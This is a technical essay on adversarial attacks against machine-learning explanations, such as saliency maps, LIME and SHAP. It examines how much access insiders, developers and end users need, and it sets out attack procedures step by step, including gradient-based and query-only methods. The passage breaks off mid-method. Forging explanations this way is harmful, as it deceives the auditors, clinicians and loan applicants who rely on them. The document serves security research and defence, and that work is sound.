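# Who can attack AI explanations: the knowledge and access needed by insiders, developers and end users

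## Explanation methods and the access an attacker can have

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that deals with reporting why a model gave a particular output. An explanation method is a procedure that produces such a report. Modern models are hard to read directly because their behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values, and people who have to act on a model's answer often want a reason for it. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a 2025 survey of XAI's security problems by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, mentions regulatory audits, cybersecurity, drug discovery and debugging as uses for explanations, and traces part of the demand to European law.

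Readers of an explanation tend to treat it as evidence about the model. Since 2017, researchers have published ways to falsify that evidence, and what an attacker needs varies widely between them. Some methods require a full copy of the model, while others seem to require little more than the ability to send it inputs and see its outputs.

### Explaining a loan refusal and a misread photograph

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a simple model. Everyone starts with 50 points. The model adds 10 points for each 10,000 of yearly income, subtracts 15 for each missed payment and adds 2 for each year in the current job. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns 30,000, has missed three payments and has held the same job for six years scores 47, so the bank rejects the application.

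The usual explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For the loan, the parts are the three columns of the application. For an image, they are pixels or patches of pixels, and software normally overlays the scores on the image as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, an attribution method based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and divides among them the gap between an applicant's score and the average score. It starts from the average, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant, then reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. In many models the size of a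 step depends on which features were revealed before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The step from knowing a set S of features to knowing S plus feature i has weight |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!, where M is the number of features. This weight is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For a linear model with independent features, the order of the features doesn't matter, and the calculation simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has been in the job for four years, which gives an average score of 83. Income then contributes 10 × (3 − 4) = −10, missed payments contribute −15 × (3 − 1) = −30, and time in the job contributes 2 × (6 − 4) = +4. The total is −36, the difference between the average score of 83 and the applicant's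 47, and the applicant learns that missed payments lowered the score most. These contributions depend on the group used to calculate the average. If everyone in that group had missed three payments, the contribution of missed payments would be zero, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed.

LIME, an older method, suits the image case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the result was a classifier that answered "wolf" whenever it met snow or a light background. Given a husky in the snow, it answered "wolf". LIME explains such an answer as follows:

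1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Ask the model how likely "wolf" is for each copy.
4. Fit a simple linear model to those answers, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and allowing only a few patches to have a weight.
5. Show the patches with the largest weights.

For the husky, those patches were snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 subjects trusted the classifier. Afterwards only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. An explanation can change what people believe about a model, which is also why an attacker would forge one.

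*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradient saliency to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class. In a linear model, the weights provide this ranking. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear approximation works reasonably well. The slopes of that approximation are the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel value changes. The method computes the gradient, drops the signs, keeps the largest value across the three colour channels of each pixel, and draws the result. This takes one backward pass through the network, from the class score to the pixels.

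### What a method needs in order to run

That backward pass uses the network's architecture (the layout of its computation) and its parameters (the learned weights). Someone without the parameters can't compute the exact gradient, but might estimate it by changing inputs and observing the score. LIME doesn't use the model's internals. SHAP is a family of methods, some of which use them and some of which don't.

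| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Architecture and parameters |
| LIME | Queries to the model |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries, plus background data to stand in for hidden features |
| Linear SHAP | The model's weights and the average of each feature |
| Deep SHAP | The internals of a neural network |

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires going through every subset of the features, and there are 8 subsets for three features but more than a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP avoids this by sampling subsets and fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs, much as LIME does.

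The literature calls LIME and Kernel SHAP "black-box" explanation methods, since they work only from inputs and outputs, and calls gradient saliency a "white-box" one. These labels describe whether the method needs the model's parameters. Applied to an attacker, the same terms describe whether the attacker has the parameters, so the label for the method need not match the label for the attacker. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP by replacing the model itself, which takes about as much control as anyone could have. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) nevertheless describes that attack as happening in a black-box setting, while Noppel and Wressnegger's survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") classes it under its strongest type of adversary. Tamam and colleagues attacked gradient-based explanations with a search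 procedure that Baniecki and Biecek class as black-box. This is possible because the software that runs the model can hold the weights and compute the saliency map while the attacker sees only the map.

Even specialists get confused about which explanation methods require access to a model's internals. Pachl and colleagues list saliency maps among the methods that work without access to weights, but a few sentences later they correctly write that gradient-based methods need the model's internals.

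### What counts as an attack on an explanation

In the basic case, the attacker changes the explanation but not the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced the idea in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), showing that two similar images with the same predicted label can have very different saliency maps. Given a model f, an explanation method g and an input x, the attacker replaces x with a similar x′ such that f(x) ≈ f(x′) but g(f, x) and g(f, x′) look quite different. Pachl and colleagues give a medical example in which someone alters a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, and a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place.

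The attacker can also leave the input unchanged and replace the model f with a model f′ that gives nearly the same predictions but different explanations. In the loan example, f′ would reject the same people, but the explanations would attribute the rejections to different factors.

Noppel and Wressnegger call these prediction-preserving attacks and describe two other kinds. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation looking normal, so that a fraudulent transaction passes as legitimate and an analyst who checks the explanation finds nothing odd. A dual attack changes both the prediction and the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe one use of this, the "red-herring" attack, in which the false explanation draws attention away from whatever altered the prediction.

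Attackers also differ in how specific a result they want. Some only need an explanation that is far from the unmanipulated one, so many results are acceptable. Others want one particular false explanation, and Noppel and Wressnegger point out that some targets, such as a map with no relevance anywhere, may be impossible to reach.

### Input, model and whole system

Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three kinds of attack by where the attacker intervenes. Input manipulation means changing the input to be explained. The attacker normally has to keep the change too small to notice or confine it to one region, and may want a single change that works on many inputs. Model manipulation means changing the model's weights or replacing the model with a different one. To pass tests before deployment, the altered model has to stay about as accurate as the original or agree with it on nearly every case.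 The third kind, poisoning the training data, manipulates the model indirectly.

System manipulation means control over any part of the system, including the software that produces the explanation. The attacker can let a biased model make the decisions and report explanations from a separate model that looks fair. Noppel and Wressnegger remark that keeping the predictions intact is then trivial, because the attacker can go on using the original model for them. The most powerful position may therefore require the least cleverness, so the amount of access an attack needs is a poor measure of its difficulty.

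In the bank, an applicant who adjusts the application form manipulates an input, an engineer who retrains the scoring model manipulates the model, and a manager who orders the explanation software replaced manipulates the system. The background data for SHAP are harder to classify because they are neither the applicant's form nor the model, yet changing them changes the explanation, as the missed-payments example showed. They fit best under system manipulation, although someone might be able to tamper only with them.

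### Knowing, reading and changing

Attackers differ in at least three ways: what they know about the model, what they can read from it while it runs, and what they can change. Papers often use a single label for all of these.

AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025), classifies attackers separately by capability and by knowledge. It lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code, limits on control over training labels, and query access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings for training). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and works through the interfaces available for normal use. A grey-box attacker has a level of knowledge between the two.

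NIST's taxonomy is a better starting point than a single label for an attacker's access, but it fits explanations imperfectly. It defines query access as sending inputs and receiving predictions, either labels or confidence scores. It has no separate category for an attacker who also receives a heatmap, and so has more information.

The definitions of white-box access don't agree either. Someone who downloads a freely available image model that a clinic also uses has the architecture and every parameter, but has never seen the training data and can't modify the clinic's copy. By NIST's definitions this person is a grey-box attacker, since NIST gives knowing the parameters but not the training data as an example of grey-box knowledge. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that look up documents before answering, includes the ability to fine-tune or modify the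 model in white-box access, so this person doesn't meet its definition of white-box either. But they have everything needed to compute a gradient, and a paper about gradient attacks would very likely call them white-box.

The term "black-box" is just as loose. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that use explanations to steal models or private data, found it applied to services that return only a label, services that return a prediction and an explanation, and even services that return the full gradient for each input. *eXIAA* (2025) describes a black-box attack on image explanations that needs neither the architecture nor the weights, but uses explanations of images from other classes. If a service returned only labels, the attacker would have to get those explanations some other way.

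Oksuz and colleagues list five routes by which an explanation can reach an attacker. The service may return it with the answer. The attacker may compute one from the model's predictions, or from a surrogate model trained to imitate it. Another person's explanation report may leak. The attacker may have privileged access, or the organisation may have published an explanatory model. Computing an explanation is fairly easy with LIME or Kernel SHAP, because anyone who can query the model often enough can run them privately, though the result may differ from the provider's if the settings or background data differ. Access to explanations can also give an attacker knowledge of a hidden model by helping them copy it.

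### Developers, insiders, providers and end users

Discussions of who might attack AI explanations often distinguish four roles. An AI developer trains or modifies the model. An insider works inside the organisation and has privileged access to its model, data or explanation software. The provider is the organisation itself, which runs the model and sends out predictions and explanations. An end user uses the deployed system through its ordinary interface. The recipient is the person who reads the explanation and may be deceived by it, such as an auditor, a clinician or a customer.

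*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of attackers who cooperate, records an attacker's role separately from their knowledge of the model, their number of queries and their knowledge of the data. This avoids assuming that developers always have white-box access and end users only black-box access. In this scheme, a client who attacks by altering inputs needs at least black-box knowledge, and may have grey-box or white-box knowledge, which makes the attack stronger.

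An attacker's access depends on how the system is built and supplied, as well as on their role. If a company builds its product on a model with published weights, a customer who identifies the model can obtain the same parameters the company's engineers have, at least until the company retrains it. A developer who builds on another firm's model through a paid interface may never see its weights. A data clerk may have no access to the model but full control of the background data for SHAP. In fairwashing, the provider is the attacker and uses misleading explanations to make an unfair model look fair, so the end user is the victim.

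### The claim by Pachl and colleagues

Pachl and colleagues reviewed over 70 publications, up to March 2024, and concluded that most proposed attacks assume prior knowledge of the model's "architecture, weights, and the XAI method used". An attacker needs the model's parameters to alter inputs effectively, typically because the attack uses gradients. People with significant technical expertise can do this, such as AI developers and malicious insiders with access to the model. Attacks that alter the model or the explanation method, or that plant a backdoor, require the same level of knowledge and access. End users are generally less well equipped, but sophisticated ones with malicious intent might use available tools and methods "if they can gain sufficient access to the model".

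The end-user clause is hard to refute as it stands, since almost anyone can carry out an attack given sufficient access. The important questions are how much access is sufficient and whether an ordinary interface ever provides it. Pachl and colleagues cite one paper for this clause, which they list in their tables as an attack on image explanations.

The statement about most attacks is also stronger than the closest earlier one. Pachl and colleagues extend a table of attacks from Baniecki and Biecek, who had observed that most attacks assume the model is a neural network. An outsider can often guess that much without knowing the model's weights. Baniecki and Biecek also noted that methods needing no access to the model had begun to appear. Determining how many published attacks rely on each assumption would require counting them.

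There is also a slide in the claim from access to expertise. Developers and insiders appear as examples of people with technical skill, but what sets an insider apart is access, and plenty of insiders could not write a gradient attack. Some outsiders could. Testing the claim against any particular attack therefore means asking about these things one at a time:

- Does the attacker need the model's parameters, and if so, the exact ones or those of a similar model?
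- Does the attacker need the architecture?
- Does the attacker need to know which explanation method is in use, and with what settings or background data?
- What does the attacker change: an input, the training data, the background data, the model or the explanation software?
- How many queries does the attack take, and does each one have to return an explanation? A single LIME explanation can involve thousands of calls to the model, so a count of explanations and a count of model calls may be far apart.
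- How much skill does it take, given whatever code is already public?
- Who reads the false explanation? An end user who can distort only the explanation on their own screen has deceived nobody else.

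## Altering an image with full knowledge of the model

The attack on explanations that best matches the description by Pachl and colleagues is a small edit to an image that changes the saliency map but not the label. The attacker uses the gradients of a full copy of the model to find this edit, without altering the deployed version. Researchers developed the basic method between 2017 and 2019, and a 2026 attack on a newer kind of model still uses it.

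### Moving a saliency map in small steps

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and colleagues treated the task as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the change δ to the image x that alters the explanation most, without changing the predicted class or changing any pixel value by more than a limit ε.

The attacker first needs a number, D, for how far the explanation has moved. One version of D measures how much importance has drained away from the pixels that ranked highest at the start. Another measures how far the map's centre of mass has travelled. The attacker can also pick a region of the image and let D be the share of importance that falls inside it. Then the attacker repeats a short loop:

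1. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the pixel values.
2. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises D, so that the new image is x + α · sign(∇D).
3. Pull back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original.

At the end, the attacker discards every image produced along the way that the model labels differently, and keeps the remaining one with the largest D. The label is used only in this final step, so nothing in the loop discourages a change of class.

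Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 rounds of this, with a step of 0.5, on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The model was SqueezeNet, a small pretrained image classifier. They attacked gradient saliency and two related methods: integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network by comparing its activity with a reference. The predicted labels stayed the same and the model's confidence barely changed. In one example, the label remained "trailer truck" while the saliency map shifted to highlight a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

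They also tried random noise, which an end user could add because it requires no knowledge of the model. Randomly adding 8 to or subtracting 8 from every pixel value (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) left, on average, less than 30% overlap between the old and new lists of the 1,000 most salient pixels. But the noise mainly changed the fine ranking of pixels and hardly altered the overall shape of the maps. The deliberate attacks did far more damage under the same limit on pixel changes. Moving the map onto a cloud requires gradients.

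Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on influence functions requires the training data as well as the model's parameters, whereas their attack on saliency maps doesn't use the training data. Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that mattered most to it. The attack lowers the ranking of those examples by altering the image in a single step, and the formula for that step includes the training examples. Across 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, with a limit of 8 on the change, only two of the original top five examples stayed in the top five on average.

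These attacks work because the class score is a curved function of the image. To a first approximation, a change δ in the image changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. In a linear model, such as the bank's scoring model, H = 0. The bank's model has the same slopes for every applicant (10, −15 and 2), so no edit to an application form could change a gradient explanation of it. Deep networks are nonlinear, and a small change to each of many thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient.

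Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate how small pixel changes add up using a model with a single nonlinearity, S = q(w·x). Pushing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight changes every entry of the gradient by the relative amount ε‖w‖₁ q″/q′, and ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, tends to grow with the number of pixels. The example is limited because every entry changes by the same proportion, so a map rescaled to a fixed total, which is what they attacked in practice, would look the same. The same push also changes the prediction. The direction that most changes the explanation differs from the one that most changes the prediction only in models with more layers. Ghorbani and colleagues checked this by measuring the angle between the two directions on 1,000 small images. They describe the two kinds of fragility as orthogonal, which is why an attacker can change the explanation without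 changing the prediction.

### Choosing the whole false map

In the attack that Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues describe in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), the attacker chooses the entire false explanation. In one demonstration, they made the saliency map of an ordinary photograph read "this explanation was manipulated". In another, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat.

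Write f for the model, g for the explanation method and t for the map the attacker wants. The attacker searches for an image x′, starting from x, that makes this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term is the distance between the current explanation and the target. The second is the change in the model's output, weighted by γ. This penalty is stricter than a filter on the label because it applies at every step and covers the whole output, including the scores of classes the model did not predict.

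Minimising the loss is difficult with ReLU networks. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a network built from such units consists of many linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece. A small change to a pixel leaves the gradient map unchanged until the image crosses into another piece, where the map jumps. To reduce the first term of the loss, the attacker has to know how the map responds to each pixel. For gradient saliency, that response is a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere and so doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels.

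The fix is to replace each ReLU with a softplus unit, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which has nearly the same shape but a rounded corner. A larger β makes the corner sharper. At a distance of 0.1 from the corner, the second derivative of softplus is about 2 when β is 10 and about 0.005 when β is 100. A low β therefore gives the search a usable second derivative farther from the corner, but makes the softplus network a less accurate approximation of the original. For most explanation methods, Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, which helped slightly. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same substitution.

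Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, another pretrained ImageNet classifier, using 100 randomly selected images for each method. Most runs took 1,500 steps. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. The false maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs looked like the originals. Results were comparable on three other network designs. The team also released a script that produces manipulated images and listed the settings for each explanation method. Repeating the attack therefore takes much less skill than inventing it did, and someone who can load a neural network and run Python code has most of what is needed.

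The "geometry" in the title refers to the surface formed by all images that give the same output. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it changes the gradient's direction substantially without changing the output. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the normalised gradient map is at most βC times the distance moved along the surface, where C depends on the weights. ReLU corresponds to an infinitely large β, so this bound no longer applies.

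That suggests a defence in which the provider keeps the original model for predictions but computes explanations from a softplus copy with β around 1. On manipulated images, lowering β brought back the original explanation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, the attack still had some effect but came much less close to the target explanation.

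### Where each piece of knowledge comes in

| Step | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|
| Compute the current explanation | Architecture, parameters, explanation method and its settings |
| Find the direction that changes it | The same, in a private copy of the network with ReLUs smoothed where necessary |
| Keep the prediction | The label, to filter finished images, or the full output and its gradient, to steer each step |
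| Keep the edit small | The original image |
| Deliver the edited image | Control over what enters the system |

The first two steps support what Pachl and colleagues wrote about parameters. They also show why an attacker could not run the published attack with only a service that returns an exact saliency map for every query. The attacker needs to know how the map would change if each pixel changed, and gets this by differentiating through a copy of the network whose internal units they can replace. Attacks without gradients estimate the same information from many queries.

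The attacker needs a developer's knowledge of the model and a way to deliver the altered image, but does not need to alter the model. Knowing the model does not guarantee access to the images it receives. An engineer who has every parameter may never handle the images that customers send in, while a patient who brings a scan on a disc does. End users often have this access and developers sometimes lack it, so a malicious insider is only one possible attacker.

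### Whether the attacker must know the explanation method

Noppel and Wressnegger list the architecture, the weights and the explanation method separately among the things an attacker may know. Of the three, the attacker may be least likely to need the explanation method, because many methods work from the same gradients and an image made to fool one might fool others. Both attacks above, however, build the method into their objective.

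Some experiments suggest that an edit aimed at one explanation method can also change the output of others. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) tested edits aimed only at gradient saliency on other methods, using 200 ImageNet photographs and changing no pixel value by more than 4. It reports that integrated gradients also changed, more than two methods that average over nearby images. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar result for an attack that shifts colours. The attack mainly targeted Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a network's later layers, but the maps from gradient saliency, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also deteriorated, to similarity scores of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.51, where 1 means identical. The predictions stayed the same.

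Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) used the method of Dombrowski and colleagues to alter 100 images so that Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, would produce a chosen false map. They then explained the same images with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance backwards through the network using its own rules. For most images, the second explanation resembled the false map much less than the first did.

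*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) also found low transfer between explanation methods when the attacker's goal was the reverse, to change the label while keeping the explanation normal. Images built to preserve one method's map produced a map at a distance of 0.01 from the normal one under that method, but 0.10 to 0.20 under three others. An ordinary attack on the label, which ignores explanations, produced distances of 0.10 to 0.28 under those three.

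The experiments measured different kinds of success, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. Those with good transfer mostly tested whether the other explanation got worse, while those with poor transfer tested whether it came to match a particular map, either a false one or the normal one. Ruining an explanation is easy, as the random noise results suggested, and an attacker who wants only that can probably do it without knowing the explanation method. Knowing the method helps much more if the goal is to make a radiologist look at one specific wrong spot.

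Someone who has the model's parameters may not find it hard to identify the explanation method. If the service shows its explanations, the attacker can run the usual methods on an unaltered image and see which one reproduces the displayed map. This comparison is useful because different methods tend to produce different explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rieger and Hansen mention that a provider could choose a method at random for each image, which would make this matching harder. Recipients would then receive explanations that differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

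Averaging several methods is a less awkward defence. Rieger and Hansen scaled each map so that its relevance summed to one, then took the mean of three methods: gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. They argue mathematically that the average error of the methods equals the error of the averaged map plus the spread of the methods around it, so the averaged map's error can't exceed the methods' average error. This assumes that there is a true explanation to measure error against. The argument also concerns accuracy and doesn't by itself show that an attack will fail, so evidence for the defence has to come from experiments.

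In the harder test, the attacker knew exactly which methods made up the average and in what proportions, and attacked the average itself. The attack raised the correlation between the explanation and the false target by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for the average. The overlap with the target's top tenth of pixels rose by 0.40 to 0.49 for single methods and by 0.24 for the average. Measured by squared error, the average did hardly better than plain gradient saliency.

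In another test, the attacker tried to remove all relevance from a square in the middle of the image. Explanations from single methods kept 1% to 6% of the original relevance there, and the averaged explanation kept 14%. Since the attacker still removed 86% of the relevance in the square, Rieger and Hansen's claim that the averaged explanation is robust even against an attacker with exact knowledge seems too strong. The images made to attack the average also stayed closer to their originals than the others did. Rieger and Hansen take this as a further sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the attacker had room for larger edits.

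Averaging therefore makes knowledge of the method more useful to an attacker, but that knowledge still isn't enough for full control. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* had already warned that an attacker could adapt to a group of explanation methods by optimising against all of them together.

### X-Shift and weights that anyone can download

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) applied this kind of attack to CLIP, a model with public weights that connects images with text. CLIP turns an image and a caption into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a caption for each possible label. It also produces numbers for each patch of the image, and comparing these with the numbers for the word "bench" gives a heatmap of where the bench seems to be.

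The X-Shift attack edits the image so that the heatmap moves towards something else, such as the ground, while the label stays "bench". One term in the loss pulls some patches towards the attacker's chosen word and pushes the rest away. Another preserves the original label, and two more keep the false heatmap distinct and concentrated. The printed algorithm takes signed gradient steps, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, and keeps only a limited number of the pixel changes.

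Babadi and Karimipour measured success by the overlap between the top-ranked patches before and after the attack. They divided the number of patches in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of three patches share two, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5, even though two-thirds of the original top patches remain. The ranges below cover three sizes of CLIP, and the third column converts each overlap into the share of top patches that remain.

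| Images | Overlap of top patches | Approximate share that stayed | Largest reported change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% | 0.004 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% | below 0.001 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% | below 0.001 |

The effect is real on ImageNet and weak on Flickr30k, and neither result justifies the paper's conclusion that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". When Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary attacks on the label for comparison, the label flipped with probability changes of only 0.0014 to 0.0061, so a change of 0.004 doesn't prove that a label held. X-Shift did keep the label in both cases in that comparison, with a change of 0.0003.

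When they removed the term that targets the explanation, the overlap fell to 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. Lower overlap means a stronger attack by their own measure, so the version that wasn't aimed at the heatmap disturbed it more. They draw the opposite conclusion, but some of the change in the heatmap may come from the general disturbance that any edit causes.

The most important problem with access is how Babadi and Karimipour describe the attacker. They write in their introduction that X-Shift "requires no access to model parameters or architecture", but in their threat model they give the attacker gradients and call this realistic because the architecture and weights of models like CLIP are public. The algorithm reads the values for individual patches from inside the model and differentiates the loss with respect to the image, which requires a backward pass through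 the weights. Perhaps they mean that the attacker never has to inspect or edit the weights by hand, but that is true of every attack in this section, since software does the differentiation. The attacker still needs the weights and gets them by downloading the public model.

The earlier researchers also used public models, SqueezeNet and VGG-16, so none of them needed a job at the organisation that trained the network. Rieger and Hansen took VGG-16 from an open software library. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* includes a medical case, in which the attack produced convincing explanations for altered images on a competition-winning skin lesion classifier whose code was public. Anyone who can download a public model has a developer's knowledge of it, so for this attack the distinction that Pachl and colleagues draw between insiders and end users no longer separates people who have the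 parameters from people who don't.

An outsider who downloads a published model can compute a service's exact gradients only if the service runs that model unchanged. The outsider also has to match how the service resizes and rescales images, because the attack works on the image as the network receives it. If the service has retrained the model, the outsider's gradients come from a related model, and the attack has to transfer to the retrained one.

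X-Shift provides some evidence on whether attacks transfer between related models. When Babadi and Karimipour made an image with one size of CLIP and tested it on the same size, the overlap was 0.44 to 0.58. When they tested it on a different size, the overlap was 0.59 to 0.86. The best transfer, from one of the smaller versions to another, was nearly as strong as that version's attack on itself, while images made with the largest version left most of the top patches in place on the others. These models are closely related, and Babadi and Karimipour didn't test a version that a company had retrained for its own purposes. They also compared X-Shift only with attacks on the label, not with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the weaker transfer exceeds the effect of noise.

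For a private model with no public relative, the outsider has to work without gradients or train a copy to take them from.

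## Altering an image with only the model's answers and explanations

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can estimate one by trial and error. The attacker submits many slightly different copies of an image, notes which copies bring the explanation closer to the false one, and edits the image to be more like those copies. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, used this method in AttaXAI, which was to their knowledge the first black-box attack on gradient-based explanations of image classifiers.

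### Estimating the gradient from trial images

The attacker starts with two images, one to alter and one whose saliency map will serve as the target. Submitting the second image to the service yields the target map t. The loss L is nearly the same as the one Dombrowski and colleagues used, with a weight α on the distance from t and a weight β on the change in the class scores. The attacker then repeats these steps:

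1. Add random noise to the current image many times over, to make a batch of trial images.
2. Submit each trial image and record its class scores and its map.
3. Compute L for each trial.
4. Estimate the gradient of L from the trials.
5. Move the current image in the direction that lowers L, and adjust the spread of the noise.

Step 4 uses a formula from a family of search methods called evolution strategies. If m is the current image, σ the spread of the noise and z₁ to z_λ the trial images, the estimate is (1/λ) Σ L(z_k)(z_k − m)/σ². In an example where a pixel starts at 200 and σ = 2, one trial sets the pixel to 202 and gives a loss of 5, and another sets it to 198 and gives a loss of 7. The two terms are 5 × 2/4 = 2.5 and 7 × (−2)/4 = −3.5, and their average is −0.5. The loss falls by about 0.5 for every unit the pixel rises, so the attacker raises the pixel's value.

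A standard VGG-16 image, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, has about 150,000 such values. Every trial changes all of them at once, so the estimate for any one value is very noisy, and the attacker needs many trials.

The method works on ReLU networks without the smoother units that Dombrowski and colleagues had to substitute. Random trials fall on both sides of the jumps in the explanation map, so their average reflects those jumps.

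The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or weights. Nor do they need to know which explanation method is in use, because the service applies it. AttaXAI is therefore a clear exception to Pachl and colleagues' statement that attackers need the model's parameters to alter inputs effectively.

### How many queries, and how good a match

Tamam and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random pairs of images for each combination of model and explanation method. They used three network designs, five explanation methods and two image collections (ImageNet and CIFAR100, a set of very small pictures). They allowed the attack 50,000 queries per image. All the altered images kept their labels. In the published examples, the false map looks almost identical to the target.

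The averages are harder to interpret. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared distance between the false map and the target was 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000 queries and 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 50,000. These distances are small partly because a map spreads its relevance over some 50,000 pixels. If the values in a map add up to one, the average pixel holds 0.00002, while the typical error per pixel after 50,000 queries is larger, at 0.000028. The match can still look good, since saliency maps concentrate their relevance in relatively few pixels, but a small mean distance doesn't prove that it does. Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance doesn't always produce a more convincing result.

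Extra queries helped little. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 cut the remaining distance by about a third for VGG-16 on ImageNet and by a quarter or slightly more in the other three cases. In many runs the distance levelled off after about 25,000 queries. The edit also grew, and for VGG-16 on ImageNet the mean squared change to the image rose from 0.010 to 0.033. The final figure corresponds to a typical change of 0.18 per pixel value. That is about 46 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 10 steps if the images are standardised as pretrained ImageNet networks normally expect. Ghorbani and colleagues, who had full gradients, used a limit of 8 in their noise comparison.

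At one query per second, 50,000 queries take about 14 hours, and 25,000 take about 7. Someone with a script and an unrestricted account could do this, but at a limit of 100 queries a day, 50,000 would take 500 days. The attacker would also have to start again for each new image, and a provider who checked its logs would see thousands of near-copies of the same picture.

The query budget doesn't include the work of tuning the attack. Tamam and colleagues set α to 10¹¹ for ImageNet and 10⁷ for CIFAR100, with β at 10⁶ for both, because those values worked in practice. They also compared eight configurations of settings such as the number of trials per round. Most settings they examined worked on VGG-16 with ImageNet, so an attacker probably wouldn't have to try all eight, but doing so against a live service would take 400,000 queries for one image. Tuning on a public model first would reduce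 the number of queries to the live service. The code for AttaXAI is public, so an attacker mostly needs to be able to run and adjust someone else's program.

Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, argue that attacks on individual pixels need too many queries and struggle with coarser explanations such as Grad-CAM and LIME. To make the search smaller, their attack paints semi-transparent coloured circles on the image and adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm. Each circle takes about seven numbers to describe (two for position, one for radius, three for colour and one for transparency), so a hundred circles would leave about 700 values to search instead of 150,000. Williams and colleagues report that the attack outperformed earlier ones on both medical and natural images.

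### Blending in part of another image

*eXIAA*, by Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, replaces the long search with a single edit. For a photograph of a dog, the attack works like this:

1. Submit the photograph, read the class scores and find the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. Suppose it is "cat".
2. Go through a pool of cat pictures and choose the one that the model most confidently labels "cat".
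3. Get an explanation of that cat picture, from the same explanation method that will explain the dog.
4. Select the colour values in the cat picture with the highest positive scores, for example the top 10%.
5. Blend those values into the same positions in the dog photograph, giving the cat a weight of α and the dog a weight of 1 − α. Leave the rest of the photograph alone.

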